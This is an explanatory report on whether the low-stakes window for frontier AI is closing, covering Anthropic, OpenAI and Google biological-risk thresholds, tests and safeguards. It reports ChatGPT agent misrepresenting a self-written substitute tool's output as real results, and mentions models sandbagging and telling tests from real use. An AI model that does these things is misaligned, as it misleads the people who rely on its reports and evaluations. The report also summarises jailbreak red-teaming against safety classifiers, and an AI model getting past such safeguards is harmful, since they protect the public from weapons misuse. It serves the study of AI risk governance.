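# Evidence on whether the low-stakes window for frontier AI is closing

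## What a low-stakes window is and what would show it closing

The low-stakes window for frontier AI is the period in which people can still notice, contain and repair a failure of an advanced AI system, or of the rules for it. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, so the models that count as frontier change over time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defined the term using GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, but newer models have long since overtaken all three.

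Many people who write about AI policy count on this window, often without naming it. They want governments and companies to use it to try out rules early, watch them fail in small ways, and fix them before a failure does lasting damage. Whether that plan still makes sense depends on how much of the window is left, and developers have given reasons to ask. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by over 100 experts, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their testing left open whether the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

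### The case for rehearsing, and the pull the other way

Nobody can write good rules for an unfamiliar technology from first principles, so rules improve through trial and error, which is acceptable only while the errors can be repaired. Most people agree that rules need practice, but they disagree about how long the errors will stay small.

OpenAI has used this reasoning to justify releasing its models. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its strategy for artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans), proposed deploying weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios and let people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, for instance because releases empowered malicious actors.

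OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds the premise that progress is gradual. Practice on today's system makes the next one safer if each system is a modest step beyond the last. If progress came in sudden jumps, OpenAI says, the right course would be to treat systems that look weak with outsized caution, as it did when it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in learning by deployment, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

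Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, extends the argument from products to rules. He compares a company's early safety policy to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that its makers publish, find fault with and revise. His reason is time. Risk management in other industries took decades to mature, and AI developers are not going to wait decades. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

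Governments are worse at this than companies, as Karnofsky concedes, because every change to a law means a new political fight. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) similarly argues that rules tend to persist even after the evidence has changed, unless lawmakers build learning into every stage of a rule's life. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, compares durable AI-specific statutes to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". Its example is a Californian flammability rule for furniture fabric, which became the national standard in practice and spread potentially toxic flame retardants before anyone understood the health risks.

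This objection means that a rehearsal requires rules that can be revised, as well as damage that can be repaired. A voluntary company policy is easy to revise but just as easy to weaken, while a statute may stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. Karnofsky's compromise is a law that requires companies to publish their risk practices and submit to audits but leaves the details open, along with public institutes that start with limited powers.

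Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early on thin evidence may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. The dilemma is especially sharp for biological weapons, where Karnofsky thinks well-grounded answers may be impossible to get until systems that clearly pose the risk already exist.

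One response is to prepare without yet regulating much. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to set up reporting duties, whistleblower protections and testing capacity now. Institutions take a long time to build, and a government that starts once the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, similarly favors drafting crisis plans in calm conditions, when states can agree on preparedness and postpone disputes over enforcement. Both proposals require less of the low-stakes window than trial-and-error regulation does, since it only has to last long enough to hire people.

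### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

The most developed rehearsal so far is the safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do. These frameworks have been largely voluntary. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards, and eight state conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 has since made some of this mandatory by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

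Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if necessary.

A typical "if" appears in the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its February 2026 rewrite. The threshold, CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The "then" was ASL-3, a set of stronger security and deployment protections. The threshold specifies who gets the help and what they achieve with it, but it gives no number for "significantly" and no baseline for measuring the help. OpenAI's counterpart, the High level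 in its framework, uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, but it requires "meaningful" assistance, which is no easier to measure.

Companies could instead set a limit on acceptable risk, as other industries do. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions about AI, because nobody can estimate the probabilities well. Thresholds based on computing power, such as the European Union's 10^25 training operations, are easy to measure but only identify models that need closer scrutiny. Companies therefore test for capabilities, so a company that announces a crossed threshold is making a claim about what its model can do. The size of the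 danger has to be estimated separately.

### Four events that people run together

A developer that says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability is describing the state of its evidence. The model may have become more capable, or the testers may have run out of tests hard enough to show its limits. Applying the threshold's safeguards anyway is a precautionary activation, and the model may later turn out never to have had the capability.

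Demonstrating that a model has a dangerous capability takes harder tests. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. For cyberattacks, testers can have a model attempt a multi-step attack on a simulated network, called a cyber range. Even a clear success in that controlled test doesn't establish what criminals would manage against a defended target.

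Then the capability may spread to actors without safeguards. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. The developer loses that control once the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are stolen or openly released. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall an open-weight model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. So even if a developer's access controls work well, they can hold a capability back only until someone releases an open model that matches it.

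Irreparable harm is the last of the four that we can be certain about, but it could happen before some of the others. If the safeguards failed, a model on its developer's own servers could cause such harm before any tester had shown that it was able to.

The low-stakes window closes when a failure would cause harm that could not be repaired in time. This happens before any irreparable harm occurs, so anyone who waits for such harm as proof will recognize the closure too late. A company's first statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger does not automatically mean the window has closed. If it did, the window would have closed in 2025, when several companies made such statements as a precaution.

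The window can also close in one domain and stay open in another, because domains differ in how much people learn from small failures. The FBI alone logged 859,532 cybercrime complaints in 2024, so defenders see new methods at work and can often respond before the damage grows. Karnofsky makes this case for fraud, where early incidents could push banks to invest in detection. When he wrote, there were no incidents of AI-assisted biological weapons to study, and the first one could be a catastrophe. The difficulty of laboratory work and of getting materials may protect people in the meantime, but Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much those barriers still prevent misuse. Automated AI research has no single route to harm, but faster progress would leave less time to respond in every other domain.

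### Why a test sets a floor and not a ceiling

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do at least that much, but one that fails may still be capable, because the testers may have used the wrong prompts, the wrong tools or too little computing power. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) formalize this asymmetry in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They rank dangerous capabilities by severity on a single scale, and the testers' estimate is the most severe capability that the model shows in any test. They assume that a model never passes a test beyond its true ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

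The size of the shortfall depends on how sensitive the tests are. In the simplest case, sensitivity is a constant, *k*, and the chance that testers miss a model that is a distance *d* past a threshold is exp(−*k* × *d*). At the moment of crossing, *d* is zero and the chance of a miss is 100%. If *k* is 1 (a value chosen only for illustration), the chance is still 37% one unit past the threshold and 14% two units past. If no tests cover the range just above the threshold, *k* is zero there, and testers don't notice the crossing until the model reaches dangerous capabilities that a harder test covers. Better tests shorten the delay in detection but can't eliminate it.

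Real tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues point out that models sometimes reach correct answers on multiple-choice tests through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. A greater concern for anyone relying on a failed test is that models have deliberately underperformed in experiments, known as sandbagging, and now distinguish tests from real use more often. A search by outside attackers that finds nothing is also weak evidence, particularly if they had little access or time.

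A failed test is still informative because, as Karnofsky argues, a model that cannot manage an easy prerequisite is very unlikely to manage the whole dangerous task. With the models of 2024, that evidence was often enough. As models start to pass the easy tests, testers must either run harder ones, which are slow and expensive, or assume as a precaution that the model can do the dangerous task.

### Who can check a developer's call

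Outsiders mostly cannot check how risky a frontier model is. Developers keep private much of what they know about its training data, problems during training and results on internal tests, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons. They also have internal models more capable than any the public can use. Bengio and colleagues find no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable, and little external assessment of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

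Companies also set their thresholds differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of the three leading developers. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm to expect from it, so a model can reach the first without reaching the second. Anthropic postponed defining a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in its February 2026 policy. Anterola and colleagues worry that a company with a weak or vague threshold can claim much the same safety commitments as its rivals while releasing models faster, which puts pressure on the rivals to loosen their own thresholds.

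They propose common minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring them. For misuse, the measure is expected harm, which is the number of attempts a year times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the harm per success. An auditor would calculate this with and without the model, take the difference, and multiply it by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights.

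The method works unevenly across the three domains. For cyber, it produces a usable calculation, but the inputs are mostly the researchers' own illustrative guesses. Even the baseline, worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, the researchers found too little evidence to support any common minimum. For automated AI research, they replaced expected harm with a test of whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress, which they think fits the language of all three companies. Anyone could use the scheme to compare companies now, but enforcing it would require an oversight body with audit powers.

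Until such a body exists, readers have to interrogate each announcement for themselves:

1. Did anyone demonstrate the capability, or did testers only fail to rule it out? If they failed to rule it out, it matters whether they had harder tests left to run.
2. Who checked? A developer's own result counts for less than one from a government institute or an independent evaluator with full access to the model, and an outside check of the safeguards is not an outside check of the capability.
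3. Did the safeguards or the containment hold, and how long did it take anyone to notice if they did not?
4. Could people repair the harm, and had they done so by the time the public heard of it?

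## Anthropic's ASL-3 protections and its later biological thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time and the first to ship with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's policy tied these protections to the CBRN-3 threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out.

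Anthropic had largely made the decision in advance. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it judged to be well below the threshold, it resolved to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted them running before it needed them, and hoped to "rapidly learn, iterate, and debug" a first version that would almost certainly have faults. This put the rehearsal argument into practice. Because the decision was largely made in advance, the activation alone is weak evidence of what Opus 4 could do.

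The test results are better evidence. In its system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which are harder to run and can show that it is above one. It concentrated on rule-out tests. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 was below the next threshold after ASL-3, substantial help to moderately resourced state programs, but could not rule out that it had reached the ASL-3 threshold. It was confident that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, was below both. Anthropic kept the option of returning Opus 4 to the weaker ASL-2 protections if further testing showed that it was below the ASL-3 threshold.

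The threshold's wording was ambiguous. The main text of the activation report refers to helping people create or obtain such weapons "and deploy" them, but a footnote reads "obtaining, producing, or deploying", which would make help with a single stage enough. The threshold covered four kinds of weapons, but Anthropic ran its own tests only for biology and relied on government partners for the rest. The first ASL-3 filters also covered only biological weapons.

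### The planning trial

A quiz measures what a model knows, but not how much it would help someone carry out a plan. Anthropic argues that a good test has to involve real people and compare the model with the internet, the most easily available alternative.

For the Claude 4 models, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric of key steps.

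The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reports the uplift, which is the assisted score divided by the control score, as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of 1.53 under the same rubric, so help with planning was growing from one model to the next. Every participant still made at least one error that the graders counted as a critical failure.

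Under Anthropic's own analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more (or a "raw uplift" of 0.8) would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the threshold to count as a pass. That was reasonable, because the groups were tiny and each group's average had a margin of 13 points either way. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same 63% average with Opus 4 would have been an uplift of 3.15, above the threshold.

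The trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not have shown that a model was dangerous by Anthropic's upper threshold. The control group scored 25%, so no model could have reached an uplift of 5. Even perfect plans from every assisted participant would have produced an uplift of only 4. A raw gain of 0.8 was also impossible, if that means 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gain was 75.

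The planning trial also tested only written work. Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real attempts, which take materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the hands-on laboratory skill that people rarely write down. The experts it surveyed disagreed about how much of a barrier the need for that skill is, a question that laboratory trials with novices could help answer. Still, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

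### Red-teaming and knowledge tests

Biosecurity staff from Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models, with and without safeguards. They noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many real actors. Expert questioning can identify steps where a model helps that are hidden by an average score. But this exercise had no control group or fixed threshold, so the finding depends on the judgment of a few people.

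The most worrying results came from two automated tests, each of which required a model to complete a long virology task and get every part right. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the ASL-3 capability and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Anthropic wrote only that the results increased its level of concern.

That restraint is defensible because both scores are based on five attempts by the model, and a novice might not be able to tell which one was right. Anthropic gives this reason for preferring the average score on a different biology test.

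The knowledge tests added less evidence. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic considered the manual grading unreliable. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts' average of 22.1% on a multiple-choice virology test with images, so that test could no longer provide reassurance. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests in this area had also rapidly saturated. One harder test did offer some reassurance, because no Claude model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past gene-synthesis companies' screening.

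### What the protections consist of

The experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model would contribute mostly through repeated help over a long project. ASL-3 therefore aims to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than block every isolated fact. Anthropic describes universal jailbreaks in its safeguards report as techniques that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field despite the safeguards.

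The main defense is a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read what users send and what Claude writes. They interrupt a narrow range of harmful exchanges. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable requests. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate science, so vetted organizations can get exemptions. Slower monitors look through conversations afterwards, and a bounty program pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. When a jailbreak is found, Anthropic generates many variants of it and retrains the classifiers, aiming to finish within days or weeks. Testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks before launch, and Anthropic says it identified fixes for them.

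Stealing the model's weights would get around all of this. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists over 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the secure systems, so copying out files as large as the weights should take long enough for someone to notice.

These controls target criminals and other non-state groups. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the security standard, not just those working for a state. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the same month, gives the critics' view. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people getting unfiltered access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal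 a model. The argument is flawed because one insider who published the weights would give everyone unfiltered access.

### From one threshold to CB-1 and CB-2

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it narrowed the weapons thresholds to chemistry and biology. The CB-1 threshold covers non-novel weapons. It still requires that a model significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, but the weapons must now have serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons.

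In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed CB-1, according to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) in *CB Threat Models*. The model could save even experts substantial time. With its safeguards in place, Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". In under a year, Anthropic had gone from being unable to rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold to thinking that one likely had, though the threshold's wording was much the same.

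Anthropic has changed the upper threshold at least twice. In March 2025, a model reached it by being able to provide substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programs. By early 2026, the model had to be able to "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons. Since 26 May 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required that a model be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to such weapons before it reaches the threshold.

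The policy describes a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. With the model, the team could take a weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse from design to deployment. If only the AI models of 2023 existed, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to do this.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 two weeks after that change. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic took the same position about its models in its August 2026 Risk Report.

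### A sharper threshold or a higher one

Anthropic (2026) says the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". This reasoning has some merit, because "significantly help" has no obvious stopping point, and a model that only finds the right papers faster is a significant help to any research team. If the fear is that AI will let a well-funded group do without a rare specialist, it makes sense to ask whether the model can replace the specialist. The fixed comparison with 2023 also keeps the threshold from rising as people get used to better tools.

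The tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, illustrate the difference. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the system card's description of a human trial with two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. It made the teams much faster but did not supply the judgment of a leading specialist, so Anthropic again found that CB-2 was not crossed.

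The blogger thezvi agrees with that decision but asks what score would have changed it, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell. Anthropic did publish its thresholds for the 2025 planning trial, though they were flawed. In the same system card, Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect" in one of its tests for novel biology, where gradual gains hide the moment a model crosses a threshold. From outside, that would look like a series of modest improvements with no stated stopping point.

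In an earlier post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the new wording counts only substituting for scarce experts and ignores other ways a model might help. For example, a model could let a team that already has a specialist work several times faster and try many more designs, which might raise the risk considerably.

The timing is also bad, because Anthropic dropped "significantly help" from the threshold and within two weeks released Mythos 5, a model that it said could significantly uplift the actors it was worried about. Mythos 5 may not have met every condition of the old threshold, but Anthropic would have had a much harder time explaining why it fell short. The revision clarified the definition but also made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic could have made the definition clear without raising suspicion by keeping the old wording as a lower tier and adding the new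 wording as a higher one.

Crossing CB-2 would trigger less than it used to. In 2025, the level above ASL-3 called for stricter protections, known as ASL-4. Under the current policy, Anthropic would extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use and send policymakers recommendations about the most worrying threats. Security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers appears only among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Because the consequences of crossing the threshold are so mild, Anthropic has little reason to cheat, but the threshold also gives everyone else little protection if it is crossed.

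These determinations still receive little outside review. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. The trust that oversees Anthropic can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web noted after the August report that the trust had not done so.

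### How the safeguards have held

Anthropic treats its top models as past CB-1, so it can no longer rely on their being too weak to help a novice, and safety depends on the filters. It now releases each top model in two forms. Fable is for the public and blocks most biology research tasks, while Mythos has looser filters and goes to vetted organizations. When a question is blocked, an older model takes over and may still answer it. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the older model was Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, called the range of biology questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad.

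Anthropic has since narrowed that range. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and that the stronger Opus 5 answers the blocked questions. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks is consistent with that claim, but also with weaker filters. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many harmful requests got through.

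Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The broadcaster WDBO reports that unnamed actors sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, including work to make a virus more harmful. Only one of the misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos, and that case was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs. These are selected examples of what Anthropic caught, so readers cannot infer from them how much it missed.

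In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed the worst known failure, a gap in its own biological classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months (blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The Next Web's figure of 133 million contractor chats without the filters appears to refer to this gap. As a result of the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from non-novel weapons, though only to "low". According to an account carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but that was due more to who was using the unfiltered models than to how quickly Anthropic noticed the gap.

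## OpenAI's High biological rating for ChatGPT agent

Two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI made a similar decision. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that no earlier OpenAI product had received that rating. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution.

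OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and the more severe Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The full definition, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background, so it excludes complete laypeople. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human.

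OpenAI had already written in June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Fortune reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 reasoning model to reach that level, though he did not think that AI could yet create entirely new biological threats.

OpenAI based the rating on its judgment that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High and that ChatGPT agent was slightly better, rather than on any single test result. It argued that several gains, each of which might look minor, could together carry a model across the threshold. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a gradual crossing, but it makes the date of the rating somewhat arbitrary, since OpenAI could have used much the same argument to rate o3 High.

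### What browsing and acting added

ChatGPT agent could do multi-step research, operate a remote browser, run code in a terminal and read the user's connected files. A user could therefore delegate a whole sequence of tasks to it, whereas someone using a model that only answers questions has to find the sources and put the steps together themselves.

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested a version of ChatGPT agent that OpenAI had not trained to refuse requests. The agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that needed at most one source, and better than o3 on tasks that required combining many sources. On ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's virologists also found the agent's citations more accurate than o3's. They found that it could handle background, experimental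 design and practical advice in a single request, which they thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

The agent's ability to act added less than its knowledge did. It failed to install a biological design tool, wrote its own substitute, and then misrepresented the substitute's output as real results. It only partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to acquire a pathogen. Seven outside experts also rated it weaker at tasks that required tools than at answering questions. These comparisons are rough because SecureBio's samples were small and the product apparently changed partway through the tests.

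Browsing also makes scores harder to interpret, because a model may look up a test's answers instead of working them out. OpenAI treats this as contamination, and it lowered an earlier score for o3 after removing more of the contamination. That is the right approach for measuring reasoning, but an attacker would not care whether the model worked out an answer or found it online.

### How the agent compared with human experts

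OpenAI ran most of its biological tests on versions without safety training and treats all the results as lower bounds on what the model can do.

| Test | Human baseline | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Average of 40% | Above the baseline, but no better than earlier models |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (108 open-ended questions) | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below both, but the best of the models tested |
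| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Above the first figure, not above the second |
| Long-form questions on five stages of making a weapon | None given | Above 20% at every stage |

The virology test could no longer rule out High capability, because even the older GPT-4o beat the human average. The protocol test was the most reassuring, because the median score among the 19 PhD scientists who set the baseline was still higher than the agent's. The tacit-knowledge results are harder to interpret, because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than carrying out the procedure.

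The seven outside experts thought the agent could do days of research in minutes. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields who already had laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skill and judgment, and the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These views don't fit well with the High threshold, which concerns novices. But OpenAI's threat model also includes a separate route in which a model helps experts with known threats, and OpenAI says it put safeguards on that route too.

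The model was further from the Critical threshold than from the High one. Specialists from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, tried to get the unprotected model to help design new threats. The model summarized the published literature well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources, and the specialists rated none of its conversations Critical.

### What red-teamers found before launch

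OpenAI also tested whether the product, with its safeguards on, would help novices. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took one quiz with search engines and another with the agent. On questions about abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax questions, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the effect exceeded that size and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. The opposite test, for an effect smaller than 0.6, would therefore give about 0.05 and 0.01. The data are evidence against a large effect but do not rule out a moderate one.

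OpenAI's quizzes, an hour each, tested ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on, so a low score could reflect either the model's limited knowledge or its refusals to answer. Anthropic's planning trial was a better test of capability because it used Claude without safeguards and gave people up to two days.

As part of those protections, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier also passed anything about biology to a slower reasoning model, which checked whether it should be blocked. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the content it should have blocked, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

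Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says it fixed each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, none of which defeated every layer of safeguards. It considered the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure.

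The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. UK AISI had access to internal information that an ordinary attacker would lack, including the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI patched all seven before launch and planned to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing. Pre-release testing should work this way, with skilled testers finding flaws before anyone exploits them, but OpenAI accepts that someone may find another universal attack after release.

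Outsiders had less information about how well the model was protected from theft. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary published the following week, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own High security standard, and said the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim of meeting it. NTI's *Risky Business* was more favorable, describing the High rating as a significant step that put safety and security first.

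### Google's alert and its reversal

On 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI's decision, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several hypotheses in parallel. Google's framework uses an alert threshold to identify models that may be approaching the capability threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the capability threshold.

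Google based this mainly on the judgment of 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company. The experts estimated that the model helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of an attack, but they disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model. Other outside testers found errors that only an expert would notice. Google added filters, monitoring and account bans before launch.

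Three developers had now made similar decisions between May and August, using thresholds that differed in almost every part:

| Developer | Who gets the help | Compared with | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | No baseline in the threshold | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known threat |
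| Google | Low-resourced actors | No generative AI | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |

Google later withdrew its doubt. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, states that further analysis confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the capability threshold. The report does not include that analysis.

By then Google had also rewritten the threshold to require that the help result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Under the new threshold, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert level, although it did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory-biology questions and about as well on virology. At least part of the difference is probably due to the rewritten threshold. Google argues that the new version tracks real-world harm more closely, and its testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time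 for people who already had training. Google kept its safeguards in place anyway.

### OpenAI's ratings since 2025

OpenAI has not reversed its rating. The *GPT-5 System Card* treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High and repeated that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. Anterola and colleagues record the same treatment for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, by which time OpenAI was presenting its biological tests as a way to rule out Critical. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

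The test results became stronger in the autumn. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organizations. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, and differs only in what it will answer and who can use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that, on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Because the weights are the same, the 15-point gap shows how much refusals can lower a model's score on a test of what it knows.

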